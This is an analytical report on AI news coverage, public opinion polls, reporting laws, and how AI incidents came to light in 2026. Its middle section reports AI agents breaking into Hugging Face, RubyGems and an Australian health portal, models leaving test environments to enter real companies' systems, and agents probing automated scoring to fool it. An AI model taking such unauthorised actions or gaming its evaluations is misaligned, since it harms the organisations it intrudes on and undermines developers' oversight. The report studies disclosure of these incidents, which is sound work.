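| Chuan and colleagues | 2009–2018 | Articles that name at least one benefit or risk | 52.9% | 47.6% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 2021–2022 | Articles in which benefits or costs dominate | 46% | 37% |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | December 2022 to May 2023 | Articles with danger-related language about AI | not counted | 44.8% |
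| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 2024–2025 | Headlines with a positive or negative tone | 18.3% | 5.1% |

A fall in the negative share from one row of the table to the next does not show that journalists became less critical, because the studies classified coverage in different ways. Suppose a newspaper reports that the head of an AI company has launched a new model and warned that later ones could be dangerous. Chuan and colleagues' coders would have recorded a risk, and also a benefit if the article mentioned one. Ryazanov and colleagues' program would have detected a warning. A researcher counting sources would classify the article as industry-led, and a program that rates headlines might well rate "Company releases new model" as neutral.

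The year also affected the coverage. In 2018, companies had many new products to announce, and British reporters wrote about them. By 2021, several earlier promises had failed, which gave the American newspapers a reason to be skeptical. ChatGPT then gave the large free news sites a popular subject with obvious new abuses, such as cheating at school.

The outlets also serve different readers. The Wall Street Journal writes for investors, who want to know which companies will profit. Of the three papers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, it covered AI the most favorably. But a paper can report that AI is useful today without predicting that it will transform the world, and the Journal used no more hype than the other two. It also ran articles criticizing exaggerated claims about AI.

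Hype and doom both assume that AI will become extremely powerful. Vicsek and colleagues mention the term "doomsday hype" for coverage that combines great expectations of AI with catastrophic consequences. The American newspapers of 2021 and 2022 mostly doubted the power of AI, so they published little hype or doom. Their skepticism made them resistant to exaggerated advertising, but it also left their readers poorly prepared for the arguments about extinction in 2023.

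### Does coverage change opinion?

The timing suggests that news coverage may have increased public concern about AI. Coverage rose sharply and focused more on danger between December 2022 and May 2023. Concern in Pew's surveys rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the following summer.

But the release of ChatGPT can explain both changes. People tried the chatbot, heard about it from friends and saw it at work or school, and many might have become worried without reading a single article. The public also influences the press. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the number of articles followed the same pattern over time as Google searches for AI, but they claim no causal link. Some journalists have to meet traffic targets, according to interviews in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019). Those targets give them a reason to write about whatever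 readers are already looking for.

The tone of AI news has not closely matched public opinion. Chuan and colleagues found that AI's benefits and risks appeared almost equally often in newspapers up to 2018. Yet they cite a 2017 Pew survey in which Americans were more worried than enthusiastic about machines doing human jobs, and 76 percent worried that robots and AI would increase inequality. In 2024 and 2025, positive headlines outnumbered negative ones by more than three to one, but half of Americans told Pew in June 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI.

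Party differences in worry about AI did not follow the tone of each side's news outlets either. Vicsek and colleagues cite research in which left-leaning outlets were more critical of AI than right-leaning ones, but Pew found in 2023 that Republicans were more worried than Democrats. Democrats became the more worried party only in 2026.

These mismatches count against the idea that people simply copy the tone of the news, but they do not show that news has no influence. Bad news may affect people more than good news, so one story about a fake video could outweigh three about rising share prices. Through social amplification, a single alarming event could also have large effects while most coverage stays neutral. And most Americans do not read the newspapers that researchers study most often.

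Agenda-setting by the news media would affect how important people consider AI more than how much they worry about it, but there may have been too little coverage to have much effect. Ryazanov and colleagues found 842 articles a month after ChatGPT's release, or about one and a half a day for each site, a small part of what a large news site publishes. This may help explain why only 6 percent of voters in Jain's 2026 poll placed AI among their two most important issues, although the amount of coverage had probably changed by then.

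Controlled tests of headlines, like those by Hoes and Gilardi, show that news can shift what people say about AI, at least immediately after they read it. The tests don't show how much ordinary coverage affects people over months, when they choose their own news and forget much of it.

A natural experiment could better show whether coverage changes opinion. Whether an AI story reaches the front page depends partly on what else happens that day, and an election or a hurricane can push it off. Researchers could compare how opinion changed after similar AI incidents on busy and quiet news days. Because the incidents would be similar, a larger change after the quiet days would be due to coverage. Researchers would need surveys every week or so, because Pew's yearly polls are too far apart to separate the effects of one incident from those of the next.

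### Company sources, editors' judgement and commercial ties

Journalists rely on people in the industry to explain AI. Chuan and colleagues found that 64.7 percent of the articles they studied cited someone from a company or business, while 29.1 percent cited a scientist. Brennen and colleagues report that 33 percent of the sources in British AI coverage came from industry and 17 percent from academia.

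Even the academics in the news often have links to companies. Brennen and colleagues took the 150 most-cited AI scholars at universities in each of Britain and the United States and counted how often 34 British and 80 American outlets mentioned them between 1980 and 2019. The 16 percent with a tie to industry received 64.8 percent of the mentions but only 18.3 percent of academic citations. Per person, they were mentioned about eight times as often as other scholars in Britain and eleven times as often in the United States. Most of this gap is due to a few famous people, since 12 of the 300 scholars received 64.1 percent of all mentions, and nine of those 12 had strong industry ties.

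The interviews that accompanied this count suggest practical reasons. One British technology journalist received at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some reporters regularly wrote stories from press releases, though others strongly denied doing so. Journalists under time pressure also go back to people who have given them good quotes, and some reuse quotes from other outlets, so a researcher who appears in one article soon appears in several. But companies also hire researchers who are already well known, in which case fame leads to the industry tie.

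Articles that cite only people with a stake in the product are much more favorable, according to Vicsek and colleagues:

| People cited in the article | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

"Invested" includes university researchers who talk about a system they are building. The table does not prove that the sources caused the tone. A reporter covering a product launch naturally talks to the people who made it, while a reporter investigating a biased system looks for its critics, and the company may refuse to comment.

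Editors and reporters can also challenge their sources. In The New York Times, 38 percent of the articles that cited only people with a stake in AI focused mainly on costs, because the journalists added their own criticism. In The Wall Street Journal, 7 percent did. These percentages come from small numbers of articles, but the gap suggests that company sources do not determine a story's tone when journalists question them.

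Editorial judgement probably explains much of the silence about superintelligence in 2021 and 2022. The newspapers Vicsek and colleagues studied mostly presented it as unrealistic, and many specialists agreed. Vicsek and colleagues cite a study in which AI experts called for more stories about existing, limited systems and fewer fantasies of superintelligence. An editor who followed this advice would have left out the risk of extinction even without pressure from a company.

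Dependence on company sources is a weaker explanation for the lack of warnings about extinction, because some heads of AI companies have warned of it since 2023. Ryazanov and colleagues found that quotations, mentions of leaders and talk of danger all became more common after ChatGPT's release. Relying on company sources could lead to more stories about catastrophe and fewer about harms that companies would rather not discuss, such as their use of people's data, but none of these studies tested whether it does.

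*AI Hype in Journalism*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, attributes hype to the whole system in which journalists work, including labor politics and the technology industry's rhetoric. This may be right, but the paper presents no data of its own.

Commercial ties are another possible reason for omission. Since 2023, OpenAI and other AI companies have paid publishers for permission to use their articles. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed such an agreement with OpenAI in May 2024. A publisher that earns money from an AI company has a motive to cover it less critically. A publisher in a legal dispute with an AI company, such as The New York Times, which sued OpenAI in December 2023, might have a motive to be more critical.

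None of these content analyses tests whether licensing deals changed coverage. But The Wall Street Journal was already the most favorable of the three American newspapers in 2021 and 2022, before its owner's agreement with OpenAI, so the deal can't have caused that difference. Ownership also doesn't reliably predict tone. The Washington Post was the most critical of the three in those years, although its owner was Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, which sells AI services.

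Researchers could test the effect of licensing deals by comparing each outlet's coverage before and after it signed, using outlets that had not signed as a control group. They would have to look at which stories appeared as well as their tone, because a newspaper could stay critical in tone and still drop an investigation. Finding dropped stories would require interviews with reporters or access to newsroom records.

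## Who holds the information about AI dangers, and how does it come out?

Newspapers can report only what people tell them or what their reporters find out. The companies that train the most advanced AI systems are usually the first to know about their dangers. They run the tests, often on models that nobody outside has used, and keep the logs of what the models did. Outsiders may notice damage without being able to tell what caused it.

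### Why developers know first

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered on its own that somebody had broken into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent. But the company did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found in its own records that its models were responsible.

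In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public data on a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and nobody in Australia noticed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed before a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it.

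Developers can also miss what their own systems do. OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also failed to act on warning signs weeks earlier. OpenAI has since been searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records for similar cases, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. No journalist or regulator could do this without OpenAI's data and computers.

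Information still gets out in several ways. Companies publish reports, victims and governments make announcements, and former employees and journalists reveal what companies have not. Outside evaluators, who test AI models or investigate incidents, also publish findings, but they usually depend on the developer for access. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's request. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did but limited them to July 7 to 13, although the activity that led to the breach began in May. METR nevertheless called the arrangement an excellent precedent, which was reasonable because few outsiders had ever seen such records.

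### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Former employees know things that outsiders can't see, but their contracts may stop them from talking. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreement OpenAI asked departing employees to sign banned them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the ban violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Those who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, the stake they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

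Because people who signed the agreement were not allowed to mention it, the public could not easily tell a silent former employee who was worried but had signed from one who had no worries.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed and that he had not known about it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his reply and the start of a second Vox story, which reported on company documents with executives' signatures, including Altman's. Even if OpenAI never enforced the provision, it could still have kept people quiet, because those with millions of dollars at stake might not have risked testing it.

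Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company released most of them from the ban on criticism. The forum post *OpenAI fallout* speculates that some prominent safety researchers may never have received the message, and correctly points out that anyone still bound by the agreement could not have said so.

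In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell civil society. They argued that existing whistleblower laws did not solve this because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many AI risks involve nothing illegal.

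The signers asked companies to give up agreements that ban criticism about risks, support a culture of open criticism, and let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization. Their most demanding request was that companies not punish employees who go public after other channels have failed. A company could object that each employee would decide when those channels had failed, and might reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. The signers accepted that employees should protect trade secrets, but they thought a right to warn was worth little if it applied only inside the company.

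Former employees became more outspoken in 2026. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said people in the industry had good reason to believe AI could end humanity by the end of the decade. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, this led several others to talk about their own resignations and fears. They mostly offered their judgement of the danger, which the public cannot check as it can a dated incident report.

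### How five cases became public in 2026

For each of five cases, the table gives the date of the event and the date the public learned of it. The delay is the time between the two dates.

| Case | Event | Became public | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16 | Hugging Face | 3–5 days |
| OpenAI's responsibility for it | July 11–13 | July 21 | OpenAI | 8–10 days |
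| Breach of the Medicare statistics portal by an OpenAI agent | June 18 | September 24 | The Australian prime minister | 98 days |
| Google's model enters three companies' systems during a test | May (day not published) | September 18 | The Wall Street Journal; Google confirmed | 110–140 days |
| Anthropic's models enter three organizations' systems during tests | From April | July 30 | Anthropic | 91–120 days for an event in April |
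| OpenAI shelves its model GPT-6.1 Astra | Not published | September 28 | The Wall Street Journal | Unknown |

*The breach of Hugging Face takes up two rows. The Medicare breach happened on June 19 in Australian time.*

The developer was the first to tell the public in only one of the five cases. That developer was Anthropic, which came forward nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's admission may have encouraged it to do so. A newspaper was first in two cases, a victim in one, and the government whose website OpenAI's agent had entered in another. These are prominent cases, and nobody knows how many incidents have never become public.

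Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also took months to report similar incidents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In May, OpenAI's agents also broke into RubyGems, a service that distributes software, but the company revealed this only after the Hugging Face breach, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

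A long delay can mean that the developer did not know or that it knew and kept quiet. Three of the cases have enough published dates to separate the two:

| Period | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Google's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the event until the developer knew | 7–9 days | At most 55 days | 2–3 months |
| From then until the public knew of the developer's role | 1 day | At least 43 days | About 7 weeks |

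OpenAI was slow to discover its part in the Hugging Face breach but admitted it promptly. An internal alert on July 19 led it to evidence implicating its own agents on July 20, and it published a statement the next day. OpenAI (2026) accurately wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but the public did not learn until the August report that the alert came three days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

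Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12. It waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there read the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days.

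In Google's case, Irregular, the Israeli security firm running the test, told Google about the May incidents at the end of July. Google notified the three companies and federal authorities but told the public nothing until The Wall Street Journal contacted it, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Irregular had also been involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. An evaluator with four large clients may therefore know more about the industry than any one developer, but it is accountable to those clients.

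OpenAI shelved a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. The public probably finds this kind of information hardest to get, because there is no victim to report it.

### Reasons for the delays

Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. Early accounts can be wrong. On July 21, OpenAI wrote that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. Five weeks later, METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. The first accounts by OpenAI and Hugging Face also differed on how the intrusion began.

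The known scale of the problem also grew. In its first statement, OpenAI described one victim. A week later it added four accounts on other services, and by October it had informed more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. The last figure may include minor cases, but waiting to learn the full scale would have delayed disclosure by months.

A company can disclose an incident before it has finished investigating. Hugging Face announced the breach in the same week it detected it, while it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. Kwon conceded in Sydney that OpenAI had learned it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

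Security is a better reason to delay telling the public than to delay telling the victim. Publishing a weakness before its owner has repaired it can help other attackers, but the owner cannot repair it without knowing about it. Services Australia took the portal offline on September 15, four days after reading the email. If OpenAI had written on August 12, the portal could probably have been offline four weeks earlier.

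Legal risk also gives companies a reason to say little. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew OpenAI was responsible. The Australian government said it would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). A lawyer would normally advise a client in that position to admit nothing until the facts were clear. But OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach within a day, so legal risk does not always cause a long delay.

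Google also argued that the public did not need to know, because its model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. It compared the events to a bug bounty, in which companies pay researchers to find security flaws. The comparison is weak because companies that offer bug bounties invite researchers, and the three companies had invited nobody. Incidents without harm also help people judge a risk, because they show what could have gone wrong.

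Critics suspect that companies' concern for their reputations affects when they disclose incidents, though companies do not mention this motive. The dates fit this explanation fairly well. OpenAI came forward within a day when the Hugging Face breach was already in the news, but took at least 29 days to tell anyone about an incident only it knew of. Google spoke publicly when a newspaper was about to do so anyway. But the Hugging Face breach was also much more serious, and by August OpenAI was handling many cases at once. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the dates of the event, discovery, first warning to the victim and publication for many incidents of similar severity.

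Disclosure can help a company's reputation too. On July 21, OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", which was both an admission of its seriousness and close to an advertisement.

Governments may have similar motives. Before the Medicare breach was public, officials worried that OpenAI would announce it first. The agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Officials also had a good reason to wait, because they were not sure what the agent had done until a technical briefing on September 22. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two days later and called OpenAI's delay unacceptable.

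### OpenAI's reporting framework

On September 16, OpenAI published six reports of what it calls misalignment, meaning behavior that does not match a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. It also set out rules for future reports in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company had come under pressure to explain why it had not disclosed such incidents sooner, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

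Under the framework, any employee can flag an incident, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. The company aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. That would be much faster than before. Financial Express gives discovery dates for several of the six cases, ranging from May 25 to August 9, so OpenAI took 38 to 114 days to publish them.

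OpenAI's planned reports are weakest on the most serious cases, because complex investigations, especially those that involve other organizations, have no fixed timetable. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have been one of these, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach presumably would have been too. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately, but this is also a voluntary promise.

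OpenAI warns that its reports do not show how often misalignment happens. The number of published incidents depends heavily on how hard a company searches for them, so a company that searches carefully and publishes everything may well look worse than one that does neither. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving the country's government websites. Without knowing how thoroughly each company searched, nobody can tell whether Anthropic's models behaved better.

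### What the law requires

California was the first US state to pass a law about this kind of disclosure. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

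California's SB 53 didn't cover the breach of Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the breach. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader bill, considers the narrower scope a mistake.

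The law would have done little for the public even if it had covered these cases. If the 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 27, two weeks before it told Australia, but to a California office rather than Services Australia. The law keeps such reports confidential, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries once a year from 2027. Developers must publish a safety report before they release a new model, so they don't have to publish anything about a model they shelve, as OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

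The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI says it spends on two days of reviewing its records. For a company that large, the harm to its reputation from getting caught is probably a stronger incentive. OpenAI opposed Wiener's earlier bill, but in August it asked California to extend this law to models still in training or testing, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports.

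SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but less broadly than the signers of the 2024 letter wanted. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company who can act on them, and can sue if the company retaliates. The law does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, or an engineer in another department who sees something alarming.

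New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents to the state. New York's general labor law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered reports of violations of the AI Act. The directive allows people to go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to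 act. This provision is close to the letter's most demanding request.

Australia has no such duty yet. After the Medicare breach, its government began to consider mandatory reporting of AI security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome this. Under all these laws, the developer has to notice the incident and decide that it meets the definition, so the state depends on the company for information almost as much as the public does.

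### Playing down the warnings

Some powerful people try to persuade the public not to believe the warnings. On September 14, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, US President Donald Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He compared it to climate change and to the investigations into his links with Russia, according to Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’*. He also attacked Amodei personally and called opponents of AI and data centers "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". He argued that the United States must not lose the AI race to China.

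"Hoax" could refer to the prediction that AI will end humanity or to the breach of Hugging Face, but it is plausible only for the prediction. That prediction may be wrong, and many experts think it is. According to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave the word this narrower meaning when he said that the president was rejecting the claim that everyone will be dead in ten years. The attacker's owner, the victim and two outside research groups have all described the breach. Somebody who hears only the word "hoax" could easily apply it to both.

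The polls do not show whether Trump's posts changed anyone's mind, since Republicans were already less worried than Democrats before September. The word "Leakers" could also make people inside the companies less willing to come forward, though nobody has measured this.

Companies also steer the message, usually through their choice of words. OpenAI's headline announcing its role in the breach described a partnership with Hugging Face "to address security incident during model evaluation". It left out that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Google said its model had "acted appropriately" and that the incidents were not misalignment, because the model stopped. Under OpenAI's broader definition, a model that enters a real company's systems without permission might count as misaligned even if it then leaves. Until developers share a definition, each can decide which of its incidents belong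 in a public report.

A company can also limit attention by choosing who speaks. Altman declined to appear at the Sydney hearing and sent Kwon, who apologized. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) points out that Altman would have attracted more coverage, which might also have helped OpenAI regain Australians' trust.

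## Does awareness lead people to act?

By the autumn of 2026, Americans had heard about escaped agents, broken security and a president who called the warnings a hoax. People who take the danger seriously can support a policy when a pollster names it, which takes a few seconds. They can count AI among the country's most important issues, or choose a candidate because of it. They can also do something that takes more time or is inconvenient, such as protesting, writing to their representative or refusing to use AI. The evidence is plentiful for the easiest of these responses and thin for the most demanding.

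### Support for rules and a slower pace

Before the incidents of summer 2026, most Americans already wanted stricter rules for AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters favored a careful approach that manages the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred to move fast and stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February 17 to March 20, 2026, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In August, 59 percent wanted strict regulation because of the risks and 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026).

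The highest figure comes from the Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, in which 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI development, and 9 percent opposed it. The question is better than most because it includes a tradeoff, but a slowdown is hardly a drawback to someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. Higher prices or a Chinese lead would be a harder test. The Fox News question did include China, and respondents still favored caution by a wide margin.

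Distrust of AI companies probably adds to this support. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, so it makes sense that people want someone else to set the standards.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults by The Associated Press and NORC from September 24 to 28. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers.

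The summer's news seems to have had little effect on opinions about the speed of AI development. In February, 63 percent of respondents told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 16 percent said they were not sure. AP-NORC later counted almost nobody as undecided, which should have raised the figure, but it was only one point higher, at 64 percent.

Whether people want to slow AI or stop it depends on how pollsters ask. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47 percent chose slowing down, while 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News similarly headlined its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. But in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on AI, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that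 advanced AI is safe. The Quinnipiac and Future of Life Institute results are compatible, because Quinnipiac recorded only first choices, and someone whose first choice is a slowdown may still say yes to a pause if asked about it separately.

Campaign groups also decide which questions to ask. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety standards won every time (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Polls by Fox News and two universities also found opinion leaning this way, so its direction isn't in much doubt, but the exact percentages from advocates deserve less weight.

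People are much less sure who should regulate AI. In February, 67 percent told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21 percent the Republican Party, and 39 percent neither. The Los Angeles Times reports that 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 57 percent of voters thought his administration did not take AI's risks seriously enough.

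*The American Voter*, a classic 1960 study of elections, argued that an issue can affect people's votes only if they have an opinion on it, care about it enough, and see one party as closer to their view. Most Americans now have an opinion on AI, but the AP-NORC figures suggest that many do not see one party as closer to their view.

### How AI ranks against other issues

Gallup regularly asks people an open question about the country's most important problem, which pollsters use to measure salience. Its results have no category for AI. The nearest one is "Advancement of computers/technology", which 1 percent of people named in September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. The figure was also 1 percent in April and August, and below half a percent in the remaining months since January (the January and February figures are from a July table in Gallup, 2026). These changes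 mean little, because 1 percent of a sample of about 1,000 is only ten people.

In September, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent the cost of living and 10 percent immigration. Gallup may have sorted some answers about AI into other categories. For example, it could have put a person who said that AI is taking people's jobs under unemployment, but that category was also at 1 percent.

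Far more people express concern when a survey mentions AI. In April, Chapman University asked 1,221 American adults how much they feared each item on a long list, which included AI for the first time. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey, says that 51.9 percent were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, making this the third most common fear after corrupt officials and American involvement in another world war. In the same month, 1 percent of Gallup's respondents named technology as the top problem. Fear of AI is therefore widespread, but few people think of it unprompted.

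In an April survey of senior congressional staffers in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6 percent thought AI and data centers would be among voters' three most important issues, while 93 percent named inflation and the cost of living.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 open letter on the right to warn, holds that existential risk is not top of mind for most people and should not be. Polls support the first claim, but the second is debatable. One argument for it is that a nurse or a truck driver has bills to pay and can do little about how a company trains its models, while a small number of officials and executives can do a lot. But elected officials tend to spend their time on what voters rank highly, so a danger that voters seldom mention may get little attention from the people who could reduce it. Both points can be right if voters need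 only care enough to notice when officials ignore the issue.

### Data centers in the 2026 midterm elections

The midterm elections of November 3, 2026, were the first large test of whether Americans vote on AI issues. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, while political groups that spent heavily to support AI development struggled to get their candidates elected. The AI issue in most of these campaigns was data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems.

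Opposition to AI data centers was already strong. In Gallup's figures from the spring, seven in ten Americans opposed one in their area, and 48 percent of all adults were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). The Annenberg panel showed that opposition was also growing.

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters in NBC News's exit poll called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Yet in an NBC News poll in October, only 3 percent had named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country, according to *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

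| Poll (2026) | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Technology is the country's most important problem | 1% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centers are the most important issue | 3% |
| The Argument, May–June | AI is one of my two most important issues | 6% |
| NBC News exit poll, November | Data centers were crucial to my vote | 23% |
| NBC News exit poll, November | Data centers were crucial or a major factor | 56% |
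| NBC News exit poll, November | I would oppose a new data center in my community | 76% |

*Gallup surveys all adults, and the other polls survey voters.*

These answers are compatible. A voter can name only one most important issue but can call the economy, corruption and data centers all crucial. An exit poll that mentions data centers also reminds people of them. Reason's subtitle says most voters called data centers "a top issue", which is a stronger claim than calling them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

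It is harder to tell whether data centers changed anyone's vote. CBS News reports that most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats, and concludes that the opposition helped Democratic candidates. But the Democrats won by wide margins, so most members of almost any large group probably voted for them. Most Republicans also opposed a local data center but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so the issue did not outweigh party for them.

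The results in individual states don't settle the question either. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who led their advertisements with data centers tended to do worse than other Democrats. Its explanation is that Republican candidates had also turned against data centers, so Democrats could not stand out by doing the same. These Democrats may also have been running in places that were harder to win. The analysis comes from a social media post, so it is weak evidence.

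The local ballots are clearer evidence because people voted on the data centers themselves. Reason counts 41 local measures, most of them proposing bans, temporary halts or tighter zoning rules, and the side against data centers won all but two. These places were not typical, since measures usually reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. Still, the votes show that people act on this concern when acting is easy and has a direct effect.

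Public opposition also changed what politicians did before anyone voted. Texas governor Greg Abbott had predicted that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin report that an advocacy group found some permits still going through, and that Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only". She won after promising a moratorium. Abbott's reversal is probably better evidence of the issue's political influence than her victory, because he had welcomed the industry and had little other reason to change his mind so abruptly.

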